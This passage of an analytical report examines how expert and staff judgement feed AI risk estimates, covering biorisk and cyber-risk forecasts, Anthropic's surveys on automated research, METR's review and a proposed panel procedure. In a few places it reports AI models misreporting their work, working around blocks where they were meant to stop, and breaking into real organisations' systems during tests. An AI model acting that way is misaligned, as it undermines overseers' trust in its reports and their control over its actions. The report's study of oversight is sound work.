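Since *r* cannot be negative, *c* can be at most 20%. Anyone who held both median views must therefore have thought AI would probably not pass by then, and most participants expected it to take until after 2030. But in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

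The current risk may be lower than 1.5%, because experts who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 may have imagined a much more capable system than o3. If o3 could pass without being that capable, the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. This explanation fits a later survey by the institute, in which the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had already passed the test. The comparison is rough, because the participants were different and the later definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

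### Testing one step in a laboratory

The later survey accompanied a randomised trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The 153 beginners in the trial had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

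| Group | Predicted success with internet only (median) | Predicted success with internet and AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. An expertise filter would probably have kept the virologists, whose predictions of how many beginners would succeed were the furthest from the results. But the virologists were arguably better than the superforecasters at predicting how much difference AI would make, which a risk model may need instead. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. The groups are small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

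Only about five people in one group of the trial and four in the other succeeded, so the result is still consistent with a true gain of several percentage points from AI, but not with a success rate of 27%.

Participants disagreed far more about the risk of an outbreak than about the trial. A quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at or below 0.005%, and another quarter put it at or above 1%, at least 200 times as high. That gap is much larger than the fivefold increase that experts in the first study expected from AI. People can agree about how much a capability multiplies a risk while disagreeing widely about the baseline risk.

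Three months later, 65 participants answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together. This may be because the trial settled some disagreements, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts, as in a Delphi study.

The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial's results, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before learning the outcome. Weighting people by their accuracy on this step would therefore lower the estimate somewhat, but the group is small, and someone who predicts a laboratory trial well may know little about who would want to start an epidemic.

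Participants also considered a repeat of the trial in which 25% of beginners succeed with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only about doubled with a fivefold gain in laboratory success, as we would expect if skill is one obstacle among several.

Across the two studies, forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but they expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. A model that used both forecasts would contain two large errors in opposite directions, which might partly cancel, though nobody could have known that in advance.

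### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have split risks into many more steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models, each of a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. The models cover attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states, and estimate the expected yearly loss in dollars.

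The researchers first estimated each factor in a world where attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and reports from security companies and police. One expert reviewed each baseline model. The researchers next linked the factors to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts then estimated each factor again, assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

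Unlike a forecast for a fixed year, this design lets analysts update the estimate without asking the experts again. When a new AI system solves harder tasks, they can use the estimate for the next level. This is useful because scores have risen quickly, from 12.5% of the Cybench tasks for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for the best system in the study in October 2025. Once AI can solve all the tasks, however, the model has no estimates for further improvement.

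Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The workload may explain some of the refusals. The model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so the IDEA protocol required each expert to give up to 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after an online discussion.

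All nine experts counted equally. A computer picked one at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. Taking all the values from one person at a time preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert is three times too high on three factors and another is three times too low on the same factors. Drawing from one expert at a time gives results 27 times too high or too low, while mixing their answers usually gives results off by a factor of 3. The mixed results look more precise only because mixing hides how much the two disagree. But drawing from one expert at a time requires everyone to estimate every factor, so specialists can't answer only in their own field.

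As with the five dam engineers, a few high answers can still dominate an equally weighted average. The human panel's average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

### Disagreement among human and simulated experts

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable.

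Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they recognised that others could be right. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some apparently took little account of being in a minority, though this does not show that they were wrong, since the whole group might be far from the truth. Other answers look like slips, such as one expert's figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another's identical estimates for all the levels of one factor.

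For the other eight models, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. They gave it five invented professional profiles, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. On the ransomware model, where both human and simulated estimates were available, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be about 37 times lower. The two panels' estimates of AI's effect on the loss sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

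The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the five profiles came from one language model and probably share most of their errors. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as panellists, mentions earlier research in which such models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss. In the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, it lowered the loss. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools could mislead these attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also blame the shape of the estimates. For quantities, they fitted a curve whose average depends on its lowest value *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest value *b*:

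$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $5 million to $100 million, which gives an average of about $24 million. If a simulated expert gives the same most likely value but a range of only $5 million to $15 million, the average falls to $10 million. The risk appears to drop by more than half because the expert is more confident about the range, although nobody has suggested that AI makes a typical attack less harmful.

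### Missing pathways, dependent steps and false precision

An estimate made by multiplying steps together covers only the pathway the modellers thought of. Murray and colleagues favoured types of attack that have been common in the past and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference. They acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack would need another method, partly because the baseline number of such attacks is zero. They also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards and leave out defenders' use of AI, which may instead make the estimates too high. We therefore cannot treat the results as either a minimum or a maximum.

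People making direct forecasts can account for pathways to catastrophe that nobody has listed. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Participants most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. SaferAI's nine models cover deliberate attacks but not such errors. However, when two experts' direct forecasts differ, readers cannot tell from the numbers which step the experts disagree about.

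Direct forecasts can also serve as a check on models built from separate steps. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. In the same survey, the median expert predicted $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 52% more, if it is rapid. If a set of models built from steps implied that rapid progress would multiply total losses by ten, analysts would have to explain the discrepancy. Murray and colleagues' models cover too little of cybercrime to give such a total, and the researchers note that wider coverage would require many more models.

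Modellers can reduce the problem of dependence between steps but not remove it. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each step, assuming success in the previous one and the same level of AI throughout. This accounts for a capable AI system making several steps easier at once. But the models treat each step as a complete success or failure, so they omit cases where an attacker gets in but leaves traces that later help the defenders. The experts also had to give a single figure for a step that an attacker might repeat several times. Murray and colleagues accept that this may have made the answers worse, and suggest splitting the questions further.

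They also acknowledge the danger of false precision and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the results more suitable for comparing risks. However, they argue that publishing numbers lets experts pinpoint their disagreements, which a label such as "high risk" does not. This is a good argument when readers can see every factor, as with the ransomware model, where the human and simulated panels disagreed mainly about quantities. It is much weaker when only the final figure circulates.

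For catastrophic risks, using expected loss is a more serious limitation. An expected yearly loss of $1 billion could mean a loss of $1 billion every year or a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion. Only the second includes a single event that would count as a catastrophe in the MIT study. Experts who give a range around a typical value may not think about such extremes. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest modelling extreme losses separately and telling decision-makers the probability that the harm exceeds a stated amount.

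## Expert judgement inside AI developers

Some of the people who know most about a new AI model work for the company that built it, and companies already use these employees' judgement to decide which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has surveyed its staff on whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and it publishes the results in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. Anthropic asks staff about a model's abilities rather than the chance of a catastrophe, but it has used the answers to conclude that one catastrophic risk is low.

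### Anthropic's staff surveys

AI that can do AI research could speed up its own development until nobody can assess or control the risks in time. Anthropic's rules for such dangers, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore set a threshold at a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims.

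Automated tests used to show that models were well below this threshold. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of them, so they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

| Model | Staff asked | Said it could already replace an entry-level researcher | Said it might within three months | Believers reported after any follow-up |
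|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | 0 (two said "near-complete") | – | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 | 4 | No follow-up |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited testers mainly from the 30 employees who used its programming tool, Claude Code, the most. The testers spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out the danger if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below a factor of 3.

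The median gain was 100%, or a factor of 2, so the model met the condition. It would have failed on the average gain, which was 220%, or a factor of 3.2. The result depended on the choice between median and average, as it did with the five dam engineers.

Anthropic deliberately asked a broader group about Opus 4.6. It explained that the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of the model cannot have an informed opinion. Organisers who filter respondents by expertise face the same problem. The average productivity gain fell to 152% and the median stayed at 100%, but both the model and the respondents had changed, so the figures do not show how much it mattered how respondents were selected.

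The 16 employees judged whether it was more than 50% likely that the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They had to assume improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that manages a model's work. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher. This time the company had not set a threshold in advance.

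Several of the five who disagreed with the majority had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Asking people about contradictory answers is sensible, but the company contacted only those on one side. Suppose that four of 16 people really think a model can replace a researcher, and that a quarter of each camp misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey would then record six people as believers, including three who misread the question. Checking only those six would reduce the count to three, while checking everyone would give the correct count of four. In this example, checking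 one side gives a more accurate count than checking no one, but it can only lower the count.

### METR's review of the survey

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the survey questions and other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question during the follow-up. So 15 employees had put the chance below 50%, and one had given no direct answer. METR expected the company to correct this in its risk report.

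METR read only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think anyone had pressed the five employees hard, but warned that people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

A more serious problem is that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. If we count "already" as 100%, the original 16 answers are consistent with an average anywhere from 22% to 66%. Even if all 16 had ended up in the lowest category, the average could have been from 0% to nearly 50%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

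The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about whether employees can judge AI's effect on their work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging them.

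METR also questioned whether the risk can be inferred from the survey. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously even if no researcher could be fully replaced. A survey about replacing researchers could miss that speedup.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The company's conclusion was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it did not exist when the company had to decide whether to release the model.

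### Later models and the Responsible Scaling Officer

By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy had a new threshold. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic still asked 18 employees about entry-level work. It did not hold clarifying conversations with them, though it suspected that these would again have reduced the number of positive answers.

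Anthropic no longer used the survey as its main evidence. It relied most on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked with the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. An officer can take account of details that a questionnaire misses, but outsiders cannot inspect one person's impression the way they can count 18 survey answers.

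Employees also estimated how much Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity, and the geometric mean was about 4. It is unclear what this figure means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses one reading, that the model was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour.

Anthropic argued that even this would not double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Suppose that multiplying productivity by *u* multiplies the pace of progress by

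$$u^{\varepsilon}$$

If doubling the pace takes a *u* of 40, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. If ε were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace and the model would cross the threshold. So the conclusion depends at least as much on ε as on the survey, and employees cannot observe ε in their daily work.

Anthropic's next frontier model was Mythos 5, which it also released with extra safeguards as Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026) for the two has no section on a staff survey, and the card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not include one in its list of AI research evaluations. For Mythos 5, the company relied on its experience using the model, unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up research, and examples of mistakes from 886 everyday uses. In one example, the model reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one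 type of error.

Such examples are easier to check than opinions, but Anthropic was looking for failures when it collected them. The most common problem, stating an unverified guess as fact, occurred in 41 of the 886 uses (4.6%). Without a comparable figure for human researchers, it is hard to tell from this rate how close the model is to replacing them.

### Invited experts on biological weapons

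For biological risks, Anthropic relies more on outside experts. More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists tried to use Opus 4.6 at each stage of developing a biological weapon. They generally found it useful for research but not consistently able to produce new ideas. Anthropic combined their findings with a risk model and concluded that the danger was below its next threshold.

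Experts also helped to set the threshold for a separate trial, in which PhD-level biologists used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. The company had originally considered an average below 4.5 errors an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this to 1.8, which made the danger easier to rule out. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change made no difference this time, but an average of 3 would have been a warning under the old threshold and reassuring under the new one.

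Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 was much closer. In one exercise, two-person teams used the model for two days on a problem in plant pathology. Teams of general biologists outperformed teams with specialists in the field, and graders estimated that a typical result represented 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic still judged that the model did not cross the threshold for helping create new kinds of weapon, partly because it rarely produced original approaches and often failed to challenge a flawed plan. The company could not test the biological designs in a laboratory before release, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

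These experts had used the model on relevant tasks, so their observations are better evidence than impressions would be, but no stated rule converts them into a probability. Anthropic describes several stages of review, in which one internal team criticises another's report before the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide, but does not say how much each expert's view counted.

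### Other developers, European rules and proposals from safety engineering

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave room for judgement in their published safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model, which may include expert consultations, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a corporate governance body decides whether the case for releasing a model with dangerous capabilities is adequate. Neither framework's 2025 version includes a staff survey with a published question and count of answers, so outsiders have less to criticise.

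The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code for meeting the duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may use numbers or categories such as "moderate", and may present the estimates in a risk matrix. The code lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information, but lets developers choose how to combine the answers. A company could therefore follow the code by using either a careful panel or a matrix with all the faults Cox described.

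In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett looked for better methods by reviewing ten techniques from other dangerous industries and suggesting how AI companies could use each one. The techniques include the Delphi method and bow-tie analysis, which maps the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other. Their use in other industries does not show that they would give accurate probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

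In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare two kinds of threshold for deciding when a company should act. A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, such as how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold sets what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably, so they recommend using them to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

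Using capability thresholds is a good way to limit the damage from poor risk estimates, because people can test capabilities more directly than catastrophes. But the staff surveys show that whether a model meets a threshold can also become a matter of opinion. Employees had to imagine improvements that nobody had made yet, and one of Anthropic's tests shows how hard that is. On a programming task, Opus 4.6 made code run 190 times faster with standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with experimental scaffolding.

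### What insiders know

Rae and Alexander distinguish three reasons why an expert might forecast better than others: private information, an understanding of causes, and general forecasting skill. Employees of an AI developer have much private information. They see models before release, read thousands of failure records, and know which improvements colleagues will finish next month.

Inside knowledge helped Anthropic correct exaggerated claims. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified, which an outsider who saw only the finished work could not have known. The company admits that it mainly checked positive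 claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

Insiders know much less about what happens after a model is released. Anthropic writes that it has a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and which abilities they lack, partly because it has no access to restricted information. Officials who work on weapons programmes may know more about this than anyone at the company. It therefore makes sense to ask employees how often a model will bypass a safety check, but not how many groups would try to use it in an attack.

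Rae and Alexander point out that all three kinds of expertise are weakest where there is little relevant history and people do not understand the causes well. Both conditions apply to an AI catastrophe. Employees' private information can improve their estimates of the early steps towards a catastrophe, but it does not make them experts on the final step.

### Pressures inside a company

Employees may own shares in the company, and a finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release, so they have a reason to underestimate its abilities, at least in a survey about safety. But a reputation for powerful models attracts customers, so employees may also overestimate what their product can do, as the early claims about Mythos Preview suggest. Financial interest could therefore push answers either way, depending on the question. The published surveys cannot show how large either effect is.

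A company can reduce the pressure on employees by making less depend on their answers. Before it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard that applied above the threshold, so that it would not have to rely on difficult and subjective assessments. It therefore had to write the report whether or not employees said that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

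Colleagues can also influence each other. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the staff survey. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he objected to how the company had reached its conclusion. A junior employee who knows that the chief executive wants to release a model, and that someone may ask about an awkward answer, has reason to answer cautiously.

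Public self-ratings would add to this problem. An employee may look unqualified for claiming little expertise in front of a manager, or arrogant for rating herself above her team leader. In workshops held by Burgman and colleagues, status mostly followed seniority, so weighting a company panel by public self-ratings could give managers more influence than the engineers who read the failure reports.

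Even employees who answer honestly and alone will share many errors, because they use the same model for the same kind of work and discuss it with each other. Adding more colleagues would therefore improve the estimate very little, but adding people with different experience might help.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to correct errors in a developer's judgement. When capabilities rose faster than the earlier trend with Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to human research. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate in public. METR saw unpublished material about an earlier model, but under an agreement that let Anthropic veto its review. Anthropic made no redactions, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish may still word criticism more carefully. METR aims to remove the general veto in future.

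### Calibration questions from events inside the company

No AI developer can test its staff on past AI catastrophes of the kind the surveys are meant to prevent. But it regularly produces facts that nobody knows yet, and it could ask people to forecast these. The clearest source is the tests that a company runs on each new model. Before anyone ran the tests on Mythos Preview, for example, a panel could have seen the results for Opus 4.6 and given a range for each new result:

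| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of a computing task, standard scaffolding | 190× | 399× |
| Error in a forecasting task (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speed-up in training a small language model | 34× | 52× |
| Complex tests passed by a newly written compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Known software flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |

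Each result would arrive within days or weeks, and one model could easily supply a dozen questions. But a model that is better than expected at one task will probably be better than expected at others too, so the answers are related. If the forecasting errors on twelve questions have a correlation of 0.5, the twelve questions count for about as much as two independent ones. The panel would therefore need to forecast results for many models. This is feasible, since Anthropic published system cards for at least six between February and June 2026.

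The people who run a test should not forecast its result, because they can influence it. Someone who had predicted a 400-fold speed-up for Opus 4.6 could have come close by choosing the experimental scaffolding. The company should therefore fix the set-up before collecting forecasts. It should also compare forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming no change from the last model, since many participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat such rules.

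Failures found in everyday use would also make good questions, because they matter for safety and can be expressed as frequencies. A company could ask how many of the next 1,000 uses will contain an unverified claim or an attempt to get around a safety check. In the sample of 886, Anthropic found 41 uses with an unverified claim and 9 in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping. Claude itself identified the problems in that sample, so people who do not know the forecasts should check the classification.

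When someone reports that a model has made a discovery on its own, other employees could also estimate the probability that reviewers will confirm the claim a month later. This would test the judgement that the company needs when it assesses whether AI is speeding up research. Reviewers would also have to check a random sample of routine work for contributions by models that nobody had reported.

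Serious incidents are the events closest to the risks being estimated, but they are the hardest to use as forecasting questions. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. Anthropic later said that disclosures about model behaviour in such tests had made it more uncertain in its risk assessment. In June, a panel could have forecast whether a search of old test records would find a break-in. That question would resolve in weeks, whereas "will a model break into a real system?" might seem to resolve as "no" because nobody had looked.

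Incident questions will be few, anyone who has already seen the records will have an unfair advantage, and staff may hesitate to predict an embarrassing discovery. A company could have someone outside the affected team collect the forecasts and hide the forecasters' names.

Informal predictions can't replace formal forecasts, because nobody can score them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected "with high probability" that models could cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher in the near future. It gave no percentage or date, and by April it was using a different threshold.

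It is not known whether good answers to these questions would predict good answers about catastrophes. Rae and Alexander describe a disagreement over the calibration questions in Cooke's Classical Model. Bolger and Rowe argue that such questions mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so they may favour a well-calibrated person who knows little over an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to measure this skill, and that it should carry over to the target question. Both could be right for an AI developer, because test results and failure counts can show which employees are far too sure of themselves, but not which of two careful people better understands how a catastrophe might happen.

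### A workable procedure

A company could combine these ideas in seven steps. Some of the steps have experimental support from other fields, but nobody has published a test of the whole procedure inside an AI developer.

1. Before testing the model, the company writes down the exact event, the date by which it must happen, and what it will do at each level of estimated risk. Anthropic set a rule in advance for Opus 4.5, though not for Opus 4.6. Fixing the rule early prevents people from adjusting it to the result, but there is no direct evidence that it improves decisions about AI.

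2. It recruits about twelve people, half from inside and half from outside, and includes employees who rarely use the model. Someone who does not report to the product team makes the selection. Studies of other panels support this size and a variety of backgrounds. The equal split is a proposal, and it works only if outsiders see the same documents and have enough time with the model. Some of the external partners who tested Mythos Preview were severely short of time.

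3. Everyone privately gives a probability and a range to an outside organiser, who removes the names. They also rate their knowledge of each question. The organiser records these ratings without excluding anyone. Delphi studies offer some evidence for anonymous answers, mostly from students and other ordinary panels.

4. The same people answer calibration questions drawn from several models. Once they have answered at least 15, the organiser excludes anyone whose ranges miss far too often and weights the others equally. Tested weights have improved estimates of ordinary quantities. This simpler rule is a proposal, and so is applying any such test to a catastrophic risk.

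5. The panel discusses the reasons for high and low estimates, and then everyone answers again in private, as in the IDEA protocol. Experts in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues became more accurate after such a discussion. If an answer looks confused, the organiser asks everybody to explain theirs, including people who gave reassuring ones.

6. The company publishes the first and final answers, with separate figures for insiders and outsiders, and marks anything it has removed for security reasons. An outside reviewer checks the summary and can publish without the company's approval. This is a proposal, though the criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey shows its value. Readers could question the result because Anthropic had published the original 11, 3 and 2 along with the final zero.

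7. The company applies its rule even if the panel disagrees. This step is also a proposal, and its details depend on the costs of being wrong.

To see how such a rule might work, suppose that extra safeguards cost *C*, and that a model which has crossed the threshold would cause an expected loss of *L* without them. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth their cost when the probability *p* that the model has crossed the threshold satisfies

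$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the loss would be twenty times the cost of acting, the company should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 5%. A survey whose lowest option is "below 50%" cannot inform that decision. The company also has an interest in a high estimate of the cost (*C*) and a low estimate of the loss (*L*), so outsiders should help to set both.

Suppose insiders give a median estimate of 1% and outsiders 7%. The average is 4%, so a rule that triggers the safeguards when the average exceeds 5% would not act, while a rule that triggers them when either group exceeds 5% would. Suppose also that each group alone would miss 30% of the models that have crossed the threshold and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that have not. If their errors are independent, acting on either group's warning reduces misses to 9% but increases false alarms to 19%. If the groups tend to make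 the same errors, both changes would be smaller.

For a catastrophic risk, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting, particularly if the company can apply the safeguards for a fixed period while the panel looks for the cause of the gap. If outsiders are worried because they have not seen a reassuring test result, the company can show it to them. If they doubt that the test measures the danger, the safeguards should stay until someone designs a better test.
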